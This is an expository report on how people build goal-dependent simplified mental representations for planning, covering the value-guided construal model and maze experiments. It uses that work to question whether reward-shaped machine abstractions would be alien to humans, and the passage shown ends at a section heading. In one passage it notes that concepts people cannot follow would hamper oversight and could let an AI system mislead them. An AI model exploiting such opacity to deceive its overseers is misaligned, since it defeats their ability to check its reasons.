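# Goal-dependent simplified representations in human planning, and what they imply about machine abstractions

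## What is a simplified mental representation, and why would it bear on machines?

A simplified mental representation is a partial picture of a situation that a person holds in mind in order to act. Cognitive scientists study how people select what to include in it. The subject also matters to artificial intelligence researchers because machines that learn from reward form partial pictures of their surroundings too, and some researchers fear that people will be unable to understand those pictures.

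Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, compare a satellite photograph of Princeton, New Jersey, with two maps of the town, one for cyclists and one for drivers. The photograph shows everything visible from above, including roofs and trees. The maps leave most of that out. Neither is truer than the other, but they omit different things because a path through a park matters to a cyclist and not to a driver. Ho and colleagues also recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers try to include every detail of a country and end up with a useless map as big as the country itself.

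A *representation* is whatever a person or machine holds in mind or memory that stands for the situation and guides action in it. An *abstraction* is a representation that treats different situations as the same by dropping details. Two streets that differ only in their cycle lanes, for example, look identical on the driving map. A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that a planner plans with. A cyclist may know the whole town by heart but think this morning only about the steep hill and the level crossing, and those two features are then the construal.

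### Tasks, plans and search

This report uses Ho and colleagues' definition of a task $\mathcal{T}$, which consists of a set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ and a utility function $U$. For the cyclist, the states are the junctions where the bicycle might be, and the actions are the turns available at each. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Turning left on an empty road almost certainly leads to the next street, while riding towards a level crossing may lead only to a closed gate. The utility function $U(s)$ gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. If the cyclist is late, the office might have a high utility and every junction on the way a slightly negative one.

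A plan, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value from a given state is

$$V_\pi(s) = U(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the actions that the plan may choose and the states to which $P$ says they may lead, each weighted by its probability. In words, the value of following a plan from here is the utility of being here plus the average value of wherever the plan leads next. A construal fits into the same notation. In the value-guided construal model of Ho and colleagues, the planner keeps $S$, $A$ and $U$ but swaps $P$ for a simpler version, for example one in which the crossing never closes.

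Planning means searching for a plan of high value. The obvious way to search is to imagine sequences of actions and compare where they end, but there can be too many to compare. Three choices at each of twenty junctions make about 3.5 billion routes.

Simon and Newell gave the classic account of how people solve problems in their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, which shares its title with their book. They distinguished the *task environment*, the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the *problem space*, the way a particular person represents the problem in order to work on it. Each point in a problem space is a state of knowledge. The solver moves between points by applying operators, such as rules of arithmetic, and judges along the way which points look promising. In one of their examples, the solver replaces letters with digits to make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT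 a correct sum, given that D is 5. The other nine letters can be assigned in 362,880 ways, and testing five a minute would take about a month. Many people finish within ten minutes because they start with the column that has the fewest unknowns (5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a one) and use each answer to narrow the options for the next.

Changing the representation can help far more than searching skilfully within one. Simon and Newell imagine a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants and ask how to pair the players so as to play as few matches as possible. There are too many possible trees of pairings to search. But every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so the answer is 108 whatever the pairings. The better representation includes only the number of players remaining and leaves out who plays whom.

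Simon and Newell said that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers to how people find such a representation, and Ohlsson (2012) still called the theory of search seriously incomplete because it did not explain where problem spaces come from. Simon and Newell did recognize that it takes effort to solve a problem within the right problem space, as well as to find that space. People who have already solved one chess problem, and so have a space to work in, do not find the next one trivial. Mark Ho later proposed, in his summary for TheScienceBreaker, *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, that people search for good representations as well as for good actions.

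### How a machine comes to leave things out

A reinforcement learner is a program that acts, receives a number called the *reward* at each step, and adjusts itself to accumulate as much reward as it can. Reward has the same role in its training as $U$ has in the cyclist's task. Reward differs from a *purpose*, which is the outcome an agent is trying to bring about. For example, a designer who wants a program to leave a maze could give it +1 for reaching the exit or −1 for every step it spends inside, and the purpose in both cases is to get out.

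MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans with representations that can leave out details of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the program's three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third estimates, from any hidden state, how good the position is and which move to make. In board games the reward comes only at the end, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training corrects only errors in the predicted reward, value and move, so a hidden state doesn't have to hold enough information to redraw the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden states are "free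 to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to those predictions. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules of the games built in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that a hidden state can be useful for planning without being interpretable as a physical state.

A learner that can ignore irrelevant details may still need a reason to do so, such as limited capacity. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to model traffic signals and other vehicles but doesn't need to track the leaves on nearby trees. Their training objective favours whatever helps to predict reward and the learner's own next internal state. They point out that a learner could remember every leaf and score just as well, and that their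 system drops the leaves because its capacity is limited. Simplification can also remove what another task needs. According to *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), an abstraction learned from the reward for opening door A will include only door A, so it doesn't help with door B.

If reward decides what a machine's representation contains, a person who looks inside may find no pawns, doors or trees, only combinations of features that earned reward. This would matter for safety because, as Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) explains, people who cannot follow a system's concepts will struggle to check why it acts as it does, and the system could mislead them more easily. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, similarly think that more efficient ways of thinking "surely exist, using non-human languages",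 as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, as reported in Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), guessed that the concepts inside neural networks get clearer as the networks approach human ability, and then turn "quite alien" beyond it. Olah's concern is about capability, and it would apply even if reward played no part.

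People also use the word "alien" when a machine behaves oddly. In December 2017, MIT Technology Review quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that AlphaZero plays chess in a "third, almost alien, way", like neither a human nor a conventional program. Hassabis was talking about its moves, though, and strange moves could come from familiar concepts and a deeper search.

### The argument from human planning

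Human planning gives a reason to question the step from "shaped by reward" to "foreign to people". Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Machines that learn from reward keep only the distinctions that reward requires.
2. People, too, keep only the distinctions that their goals require.
3. People understand one another's representations.
4. So dependence on reward does not by itself make an abstraction alien.
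5. So a difference in purpose is what would make it alien.

AI researchers already describe premise 1 in terms that would also suit premise 2. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) starts from the idea that an agent, especially one with limited capacity, cannot represent the world in all its complexity and so must be able to ignore what is "irrelevant for its purposes". Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explain their program, *MuZero*, to the public with a human example: knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops in the air. The word "only" makes both premises strong. For machines it holds at best where capacity is limited, as the case of the leaves showed, and for people it has to be tested by experiment. Premise 3 rests for now on everyday experience, such as the fact that a cyclist who has never driven can read a driving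 map.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate conclusions that need different amounts of support. Step 4 is the claim that not everything that depends on reward is alien, so one good counterexample is enough to support it. Human representations provide one if they depend on goals in the way that a machine's depend on reward, and people understand them anyway. The first condition is the weak point, since a goal and a reward signal may not shape a representation in the same way.

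The first four steps do not establish step 5's claim about the cause of foreignness. A machine can differ from a person in its senses, memory, training history and ability, as well as in its purpose. One or more of these differences might make its abstractions hard to follow. Cases in which only the purpose differs, and people still fail to understand the machine's abstractions, would support step 5.

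*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, supplies half of such a case as a thought experiment. Two programs play a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, moving a cursor and flipping the colour of the square beneath it. Both have the same view of the grid, and both must be too short to list what to do in every situation. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The post's author expects the first program to form the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "middle". If so, the difference in purpose alone would have produced different abstractions. But people can easily understand both pairs, so a different abstraction need not be an alien one, and assessing step 5 requires a clear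 definition of "alien".

### Three degrees of "alien"

In the mildest sense, a foreign abstraction is one that is *unfamiliar until somebody names the purpose*. Del Rivo's example is the chess pawn. Players treat a piece of wood as a pawn, and any other piece would do as well, because its grain and weight make no difference to the game. This way of sorting objects would look arbitrary to someone who had never heard of games, but it would make sense once they learned what the players were trying to do. Del Rivo adds that nobody would invent such a concept without having the game in mind. Categories that people make up for an occasion, such as things to buy for a party, are foreign in this sense at most.

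Other abstractions are *learnable only with long effort*, and knowing their purpose helps little. Del Rivo imagines a present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. The physicist could explain in a sentence what a radio is for, but the audience would still be centuries of physics away from understanding how it works. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that even people who badly wanted to understand the honeybee's dance, which tells other bees where to find nectar, needed years of study. A commenter on Soto and Wentworth's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a 2024 LessWrong conversation, suggests that some ideas come slowly because a new abstraction may rest on many layers of lower ones, which a learner with limited time may never finish learning.

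The strongest sense is *not expressible in any terms people have*. Del Rivo has this in mind when asking whether a machine might think in ways "incommensurable with our ordinary ways of thinking". Whether anything fits this sense is disputed. The same commenter on Soto and Wentworth's conversation thinks that an AI could acquire an objective with no compact description in human concepts. A reply in the thread holds that people could pick up basically any natural abstraction, meaning roughly one that the world itself favours, once they paid attention. These views may be closer than they sound, because an objective with no compact description could still have a very long one. It would then be very hard to learn but not, strictly, beyond expression. Failing to understand something doesn't show whether it is very hard to learn or impossible to express. Before anyone had worked out the bees' dance,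 an observer could not have known whether doing so would take ten more years or was impossible.

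## How should a planner with limited attention decide what to leave out?

It is hard to test whether people keep only the distinctions their goals require without first working out which distinctions those are. The value-guided construal model of Ho and colleagues does this by selecting the construal that an ideal planner would form if every detail held in mind carried a penalty.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a driver who wants to overtake on a highway. The driver can see the car ahead, a car in the passing lane and a car parked at the roadside. A driver who thinks only about the car ahead may pull out and hit the one in the passing lane, so thinking about both is worth the effort. Thinking about the parked car as well would take more effort and change nothing, so the best construal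 contains only the other two cars.

### Building the simplified task

In the model, a planner builds a construal out of cause-and-effect relations. In Ho and colleagues' example of moving around a living room, one relation is that a person who walks into the couch will hit it, and another is that pulling on the coffee table moves it. A person can foresee backing into the couch while pulling the table only if they have both relations in mind.

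The planner starts with a list of $N$ primitive relations, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$. Each $\phi_i(s' \mid s, a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that relation fits with action $a$ leading from state $s$ to state $s'$. A construal $c$ is any subset of the list. To get the simplified transition function, the planner multiplies the members of the subset together:

$$P_c(s' \mid s, a) \propto \phi_i(s' \mid s, a) \times \phi_j(s' \mid s, a) \times \cdots$$

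Here $\phi_i$, $\phi_j$ and so on are the members of $c$, and $\propto$ means that the planner rescales the products so that the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. Machine learning researchers call this way of combining distributions a *product of experts*. Because the planner multiplies the values, a zero from any one relation rules out an outcome, whatever the other values are. Leaving a relation out has the same effect as setting it to 1 everywhere, so it rules out nothing.

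Ho and colleagues tested the model with grid mazes in which people steer a dot around obstacles to a goal. The movement relation gives a probability of 0.99999 that pressing an arrow key moves the dot one square and 0.00001 that the dot stays where it is. If an obstacle fills the next square, its relation gives 0 to entering the square and 1 to staying put. Multiplying the two relations gives 0 for moving and 0.00001 for staying, which rescale to 0 and 1, so the dot can't get through. Without the 0.00001 chance of staying put, both products would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. If the planner leaves the obstacle out, only the movement relation remains, and in the planner's mind the dot can pass through.

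Ho and colleagues describe the procedure as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a construal, and the inner loop finds the best plan for it, written $\pi_c$, by searching in the simplified task as if it were the real one. The outer loop then needs a way to compare these plans.

### Scoring the plan in the real task

A plan can look excellent in a simplified task because the task leaves out whatever would go wrong. The person who forgets the couch expects to move the table without trouble, and then trips. For this reason Ho and colleagues compute the plan with $P_c$ but score it with the real transition function $P$:

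$$U(\pi_c) = U(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_P\big[V_{\pi_c}(s_1)\big].$$

Here $s_1$ is the state that follows the first action, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under the real probabilities. This is the ordinary value of a plan from the starting state. The simplification affects only which actions the plan contains, and the real world determines where those actions lead. The *value of representation* of a construal is then this utility minus a cost for holding the construal in mind:

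$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $|c|$ is the number of relations in the construal. Ho and colleagues choose a plain count because it tracks the length of a program that would spell out the simplified task in terms of the primitives. They mention other possible costs, such as the computing that a particular planning method needs, or a hard limit on capacity. The count also fixes an exchange rate. Each step in their mazes costs 1 until the dot reaches the goal, so keeping one obstacle in mind is as costly as walking one extra square.

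The equation implies that the best construal never includes a relation that could be dropped without changing $U(\pi_c)$, because dropping it would raise the VOR by 1. This gives the "only" in premise 2 an exact meaning. A relation that improves the plan should still be left out if it raises $U(\pi_c)$ by less than 1.

In a plain-language account of the model, Ho and colleagues offer a quick test of whether an obstacle matters, which is to ask if removing it would change the best route. In one of their mazes, removing obstacle A would open a path through the lower right, so A belongs in the construal. Removing B or C would not change the best route, so the planner can ignore both.

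The test works well as a guide, but its results can differ from the equation's. An obstacle may change the best route but save less than the 1 that the equation subtracts for including it, in which case the planner should ignore it. The test can also miss obstacles that matter. If two fallen trees block the same path, removing either one leaves the path impassable, so neither matters on the test. But a planner who ignores both will walk into them, and the best construal contains exactly one. This is why the model scores whole subsets of obstacles instead of one obstacle at a time.

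A planner can leave out details that don't affect how well things turn out, even if they affect what happens along the way. In *“Just in Time” World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a task in which people predict where a falling ball will land. Some bumpers may deflect the ball without changing where it lands. A value-guided construal omits those bumpers, even though an accurate description of the ball's path would have to include them.

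People will not always hit on the best construal, so the model turns values into probabilities with a *softmax* rule:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(c)/\alpha\}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. When it is low, the planner almost always picks the best construal, and when it is high, the choice is closer to random. The probability that the planner has a particular obstacle in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. An earlier version of the article, *Control of mental representations in human planning* (2021), sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, which makes the predictions nearly all-or-nothing. Of the 84 obstacles in the first set of mazes, only two had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

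### An invented example with two obstacles

Suppose a cyclist wants to reach the office, and each minute on the road lowers a plan's utility by 1. The direct road runs over a level crossing (obstacle A). It takes 8 minutes with the gate open, but the gate is down, which adds 6 minutes on average. Another road goes over a bridge and takes 10 minutes. There are also roadworks (obstacle B) on the way to the library, nowhere near either road to the office.

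A cyclist who leaves the crossing out of the construal will choose the direct road, expecting a value of −8 and getting −14. The score is the −14. A cyclist who includes the crossing will choose the bridge and get −10. Thinking about the roadworks makes no difference to either plan. Subtracting 1 for each obstacle in mind gives the values in the column for the office:

| Obstacles in the construal | VOR, office | VOR, library | VOR, office, low stakes |
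|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −14 | −14 | −2.8 |
| A (crossing) | −11 | −15 | −3 |
| B (roadworks) | −15 | −11 | −3.8 |
| Both | −12 | −12 | −4 |

The best construal for the trip to the office contains only the crossing. At a temperature of 1, the softmax weights relative to that construal are 1 for the crossing alone, 0.37 for both obstacles, 0.05 for neither and 0.02 for the roadworks alone, which add up to 1.44. The construals that contain the crossing make up 1.37 of this total, so the cyclist thinks about the crossing with probability 0.95. Those that contain the roadworks make up 0.39, so the cyclist thinks about the roadworks with probability 0.27, even though doing so is useless for this trip. At the temperature of 0.1 that Ho and colleagues used, that probability would fall to about one in 22,000.

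If the cyclist is going to the library instead, the direct road runs through the roadworks and the crossing is out of the way. There is again a slower way round, and the travel times are the same as before. A and B swap roles, and the cyclist now includes the roadworks with probability 0.95 and the crossing with probability 0.27. The town, the list of primitives and the real transition function are unchanged. Only $U$ differs, because the time penalty now stops at the library instead of the office.

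In the last column, the cyclist is going to the office again but is in no hurry, so each minute lowers utility by only 0.2, and all the utilities shrink to a fifth. Including the crossing now raises utility from −2.8 to −2, but this gain of 0.8 is less than the 1 deducted for including it. The best construal is therefore empty, with a value of −2.8 against −3 for the construal with only the crossing. The ideal planner rides up to the crossing and waits, even though the bridge is still quicker. At a temperature of 1, the probability of including the crossing drops from 0.95 to 0.45, and for the roadworks it remains 0.27.

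So changing the cyclist's goal changes which details the cyclist keeps, while changing the stakes changes how many. The two effects are separate here because the trips mirror each other. Switching to a trip with more obstacles would change both. However urgent the trip to the office becomes, the best construal still leaves out the roadworks, because including them has zero value for that trip and higher stakes only multiply that value.

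Dividing all the utilities by five ranks the construals in the same order as multiplying the attention penalty for each detail by five. A cyclist who doesn't much care about being late may therefore leave out the same details as one who cares a great deal but is exhausted. An observer who knew only which details each cyclist had in mind could not tell whether they differed in what they wanted or in how much attention they could spare. On this model, goals and the attention penalty together shape a representation, so premise 2 is too simple if it means that goals alone do.

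### Revising the construal along the way

The planner described so far forms one construal at the start and keeps it. Ho and colleagues also work out a version in which the planner can revise it at every step. What the planner chooses at each state $s$, with construal $c$ already in mind, is a new construal $c'$. The best value obtainable from there is

$$V(s, c) = U(s) + \max_{c'} \Big[ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, c')\, V(s', c') - |c' - c| \Big].$$

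Here $P(s' \mid s, c')$ is the real probability of reaching $s'$ from $s$ when the planner takes the action given by the plan for $c'$. The term $|c' - c|$ is a penalty of 1 for each relation in the new construal that was not in the old one. Keeping or dropping a relation adds no penalty. Ho and colleagues point out that without this term, the planner could change the entire construal at every step without penalty.

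Suppose a cyclist has to go to the office and then to the library. With a fixed construal, the cyclist holds both the crossing and the roadworks in mind from the start, which takes 2 units of attention. If the construal can be revised, the cyclist can use 1 unit for the crossing, forget it once over the bridge, and use 1 unit for the roadworks on leaving the office. The total is the same, but the cyclist never has to hold both in mind at once.

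This version also predicts how long a detail stays in mind, as well as whether it enters. Once an obstacle no longer matters, keeping it and dropping it have equal value, so under the softmax rule the planner drops it about half the time at each step. Putting it back would carry a penalty of 1, so it tends to stay out. The planner is more likely to keep a detail it will still need, because dropping it means incurring the penalty again later. As Chen and colleagues describe, obstacles near the start of a route therefore fade early, while those near the goal stay relevant throughout and should leave a stronger memory. Of the four variants of Ho and colleagues' model, Chen and colleagues chose this one as the rival to their own model because it fits people's behaviour best.

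A later study from the same line of work, *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023), considers one penalty for representing the details of a task and another for switching between representations. It uses them to explain why people can be flexible and inflexible at the same time, as in functional fixedness, the failure to see a new use for a familiar object. The two-obstacle example shows how a switching penalty could have this effect. A cyclist who has just been to the office has the crossing in mind. For the trip to the library, keeping that construal is worth −15, and changing to the roadworks is worth −11 minus the switching penalty. If the penalty is more than 4, it is best to keep the old construal and accept the delay. A person's construal may therefore reflect an earlier goal as well as the present one.

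### An ideal, not a mental process

To calculate their predictions, Ho and colleagues list every possible construal, plan with each one and score the results. A maze with seven obstacles has $2^7 = 128$ construals, so it needs 128 rounds of planning. They do not claim that people do this. The equations give a *normative standard*, the best construal, which experimenters can compare with what people have in mind. A person might come close to it without this search, just as a cyclist can keep to the shortest road out of habit.

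Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, agree that the mind is unlikely to perform the exhaustive calculation. Chen and colleagues add a stronger objection, that scoring a construal exactly takes more work than it saves. The model can still serve as a standard despite both points, but they leave open how anyone could meet it.

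A standard like this helps researchers describe how people depart from it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspected that attention spills over from one object to its neighbours. They took the model's probability for each obstacle and averaged it with the mean probability of the obstacles within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle with a probability of 0, surrounded by relevant ones with a probability of 1, rises to 0.5. In this version of the model, people keep some details in mind that their goal doesn't require, only because those details are near relevant ones.

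Past experience can also make a construal differ from the ideal one. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term to the VOR inside the softmax, so that a planner may favour or neglect certain kinds of object regardless of the current task. They suggest that someone who has driven for years in North Dakota will look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not. In TheScienceBreaker, Ho similarly suggests that knowing the queen is the strongest piece in chess may lead a player to consider construals that include it.

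Banerjee and colleagues simulated the effect in a small driving game. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the game, and driving on ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who plans with every detail avoids both patches of ice on the road. Two other simulated drivers have the same goal and differ only in how strongly they are biased against thinking about ice. The one with a bias of −10 drives over the first patch but steers around the second, where ignoring the ice is risky enough to outweigh the bias. The one with a bias of −100 crosses both patches and risks sliding into the parked cars.

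### What the planner starts with

The model simplifies only the transition function. A planner who ignores all the obstacles in an 11-by-11 maze still distinguishes 121 squares, moves one square at a time and knows exactly what each square is worth. Real planners can probably simplify states, actions and utilities too. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues note that a coarser grid has fewer points at which to choose a turn, and each such point multiplies the number of possible routes.

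A construal is an abstraction over whole tasks. Two mazes that differ only in an ignored obstacle become the same maze and get the same plan. A construal does not merge different positions within a maze, although a program such as MuZero is free to, and this difference limits how closely human and machine abstractions can be compared.

Banerjee and colleagues relax part of the restriction. In their version, a construal is a set of objects, and the planner deletes every other object from the state, which changes the simplified reward too. A driver who has deleted a traffic cone plans as though hitting it carried no penalty. In Ho and colleagues' version, the planner always knows each state's reward.

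Both versions still begin with a list of things the planner could think about. In the mazes, the list consists of the obstacles, which the experimenters drew. In the living room, it includes the couch and the coffee table. The model explains how a planner selects from such a list given a goal, but not how the planner came to divide the room into couches and tables. Ho and colleagues raise this issue when they ask how the need to form construals might affect the way people learn basic representations such as object concepts.

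Because every construal in this model is a subset of a familiar list, its parts are familiar whatever goal produced it. Another person might not understand why the cyclist is thinking about the roadworks, but would know what roadworks are. A different goal can therefore produce an abstraction that seems alien only until someone explains its purpose. If a learner makes its own primitives, though, even the parts of its abstractions may be unfamiliar.

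In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) ask where the list of elements comes from. They observe that people had to construct the concepts of force, mass and acceleration, and kept them because they remained useful. Unlike VOR, which scores a set of elements by its value to a single plan, their measure, *representational empowerment*, scores a new element by how much it expands what an agent will be able to model and plan in future.

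Dai and colleagues first studied how people choose among levels of detail that are fixed in advance. They asked 70 people to work out how a set of flasks affected one another, and let them observe the flasks at a coarse, medium or fine grain. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose the medium grain 43% of the time, the fine 38% and the coarse 19%. Over successive tasks they moved towards the medium grain, which was detailed enough for their goals. Choosing a coarser grain merges the values of things instead of omitting the things, a kind of simplification that the maze model lacks.

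In a further experiment, a language model proposes new concepts and actions for a planning program, instead of the program choosing from a list it is given. The program tries out each proposal and keeps it if it makes enough previously unreachable goals achievable to outweigh the complexity of representing it. This tradeoff between usefulness and complexity is much the same as in VOR, but here it determines what goes on the list. The resulting lists were more compact than those of the competing methods and carried over better to new tasks. However, the language model learned from text that people wrote, so much of the program's vocabulary may come from them.

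## Do people leave out what their plan does not need?

If people plan with value-guided construals, they should finish a maze knowing more about the obstacles that affected their best route than about the others. Ho and colleagues tested this prediction in four online planning experiments with a total of 825 people.

### Awareness after the maze

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes. Every maze had black walls in the shape of a plus sign at its centre and seven blue obstacles around them. Participants steered a circle to the goal with the arrow keys, and earned ten cents per maze if they avoided long pauses. Ho and colleagues then highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants how aware of each one they had been at any point. They collected the answers on an eight-point scale and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

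People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model includes. When the model's probability for an obstacle rose by one standard deviation, the average rating rose by 0.133. The model gives nearly every obstacle a probability close to 0 or 1, so this amounts to a rating gap of roughly 0.3 between obstacles in the construal and those outside it. A gap of 1 would mean that people were fully aware of everything they needed and unaware of the rest. Imprecise ratings may partly explain why the gap is smaller, but the result supports a preference for relevant details more than it supports the "only" in premise 2.

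The second experiment, with 162 people, tested whether participants had become aware of obstacles by steering past them rather than by planning. The obstacles vanished at the first step but still blocked the way, so participants had to plan the whole route beforehand. On a random half of the trials, the maze ended after two steps and participants were questioned immediately. The model predicted the ratings almost as well as before, with a rise of 0.115 on the complete trials and 0.106 on the shortened ones.

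### Obstacles far from the route

Obstacles that matter to a plan often lie beside the route, so people might notice them only because they are nearby. To separate the effects of relevance and proximity, Ho and colleagues designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles that matter to the plan but lie far from the best path. The level crossing in the cyclist example is such an obstacle, because the cyclist considers its closed gate when choosing the bridge but never goes near it.

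In the third experiment, 156 people solved these mazes, again without seeing the obstacles as they moved. Half of them took a memory test instead of rating their awareness. After each maze, they saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and were asked to pick the one that had been in the maze and rate their confidence. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence, as well as the other half's awareness ratings. In their reply to a reviewer, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues highlight that people remembered relevant obstacles far from the path better than irrelevant ones close to it. If nearness alone determined memory, people would have remembered the closer ones better.

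The fourth experiment recorded which obstacles people looked at while planning. Participants saw the start and the goal, but each obstacle was visible only while they hovered over it with the mouse. Once they began to move through the maze, they could not uncover any more. Ho and colleagues ran this version with 167 people on the original twelve mazes and with 179 on the critical ones. In both sets, people were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model includes, and they kept them in view for longer. Chen and colleagues later fitted the hovering data more closely with a different account of how construals form, but people leave out obstacles in that account too.

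### Looking, moving and searching

People who plan a route through a maze also look at it and then move through it, and either could make some obstacles more memorable. Ho and colleagues ran control experiments with a further 660 people to measure these effects. For the memory test, 88 new people saw patterns identical to the mazes, each for as long as one of the planners had studied the maze before moving. They had to press a key if a red dot appeared, and then answered the same questions as the planners. If some obstacles are easy to remember because of their shape or position, these people should remember them too.

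Another 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" that appeared every two steps along the path one of the planners had taken. They made the same moves without planning a route, so their answers show what a person remembers just from moving through the maze.

Ho and colleagues then used the average answers of both control groups, together with the model, to predict the planners' answers. The model still improved the prediction on all three measures. Its coefficient fell from 0.648 to 0.58 for recall accuracy, from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence, and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness. Looking and moving can therefore explain well over half of the model's apparent effect on confidence and awareness, but little of its effect on whether people pick the right obstacle. This makes the recall test the better evidence, even though fewer people took it.

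People might also remember relevant obstacles as a by-product of searching for a route. Someone who holds the entire maze in mind and tries one path after another will encounter some obstacles more often than others, even without simplifying the maze. To measure this effect, Ho and colleagues ran two standard search programs 200 times on each maze and counted how often each program encountered each obstacle. Such programs do much of their searching near the start and in dead ends that look promising, so they also encounter obstacles that turn out not to matter.

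These two counts were among ten rival predictors. A third measured how much an obstacle overlapped with the squares a person would expect to cross if the maze were empty. A fourth was the obstacle's distance from the nearest bottleneck, a narrow place that connects two larger regions. Five more were its distances from the start, the goal, the central walls, the centre of the grid and the path taken. The last was the step at which the person came closest to it.

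Ho and colleagues put all ten predictors into one statistical model, along with the version of value-guided construal in which the planner can revise the construal along the way. They then removed each predictor in turn and measured how much the fit worsened for nine measures: three sets of awareness ratings, recall accuracy, confidence, and the chance and duration of hovering in each set of mazes. Removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit for every measure. When they allowed only two predictors, the best pair always included value-guided construal. Search and position may well affect what people notice, but they do not make the construal model redundant.

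Ho and colleagues' model still leaves some variation between obstacles for other theories to explain. They tuned the model's randomness separately for each measure to get the closest match. The tuned model accounted for 87% of the variation in average recall accuracy, 53% in awareness in the first experiment, and 30% in hovering time in the original mazes. These figures are for averages over many people, so the match for any one person would probably be looser.

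### One purpose throughout

The start, the goal and the obstacles changed from one maze to the next, but the purpose was always to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. Ho and colleagues therefore showed that people are sensitive to what matters for a plan, but did not compare two purposes in the same scene. In the cyclist example, this would be like showing that people riding to the office think about the crossing more than the roadworks, without also testing the same people on a ride to the library through the same streets.

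That comparison would be valuable because each obstacle would be its own control. The roadworks would have the same size, colour and position on both trips, so if people remembered them on only one, the destination would have to be the reason. Without that comparison, support for premise 2 is indirect. An obstacle's relevance depends on where the goal is, and people's memory follows relevance, so it is reasonable to expect that moving the goal would change what they remember. An experiment to test this has to keep the stimulus the same and change the task.

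### More colours to remember

Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, studied how much people retain from a glance at a simple display. In each of three experiments, 30 students looked for half a second at a 7-by-7 array of circles in four colours, then chose the most common colour, either from all four or from two of them. Lee and colleagues compared three models of what people still have in mind when they choose: only the colour that seemed most common, the two that seemed most common, or all four.

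Other psychologists had earlier found support for the one-colour model and took this as a sign that perception passes little information on to decisions. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the most common colour was always among the options in the earlier task. Participants who remembered that colour could ignore the rest, so they had no reason to remember more, even if they could.

They therefore added pairs that left out the most common colour. In the first experiment, one phase had none of these pairs, and in the other they made up a third of the trials. The most common colour filled 16 circles and each of the others filled 11. The result was inconclusive, because the models fitted about equally well in both phases. In the second experiment, the colours filled 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles, and the two-colour model did best. Two colours were enough to answer every question correctly except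 the comparison of the two rarest. In the third experiment, the colours filled 23, 19, 6 and 1 circles, and that comparison made up half of the trials. The four-colour model did best by a wide margin.

People's representations thus seemed to get richer as the task demanded more. But the experiments differed in their mix of colours and their participants as well as their questions. The mix of colours stayed fixed only between the two phases of an experiment, and the evidence from that comparison supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. In the second experiment, the four-colour model fit worse than the two-colour model by 5.17 points in the easier phase and 2.49 in the harder one, on a standard measure of fit. Lee and colleagues require a gap of at least 3 points before they prefer one model to another.

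The order of the phases made a larger difference. On the pairs that left out the most common colour, the four-colour model trailed by 18.26 points among people who did the easier phase first, but by only 1.21 among those who started with the harder phase. Both groups had the same mix of colours and kinds of question. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first group carried over a habit of ignoring the rarer colours.

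The purpose did not change in these experiments either, since participants always had to pick the more common colour. The experiments varied how much detail participants needed to do so. The results are therefore evidence about how much people represent. The argument about machines also needs evidence that a new purpose changes which things people represent.

### Two purposes for the same objects

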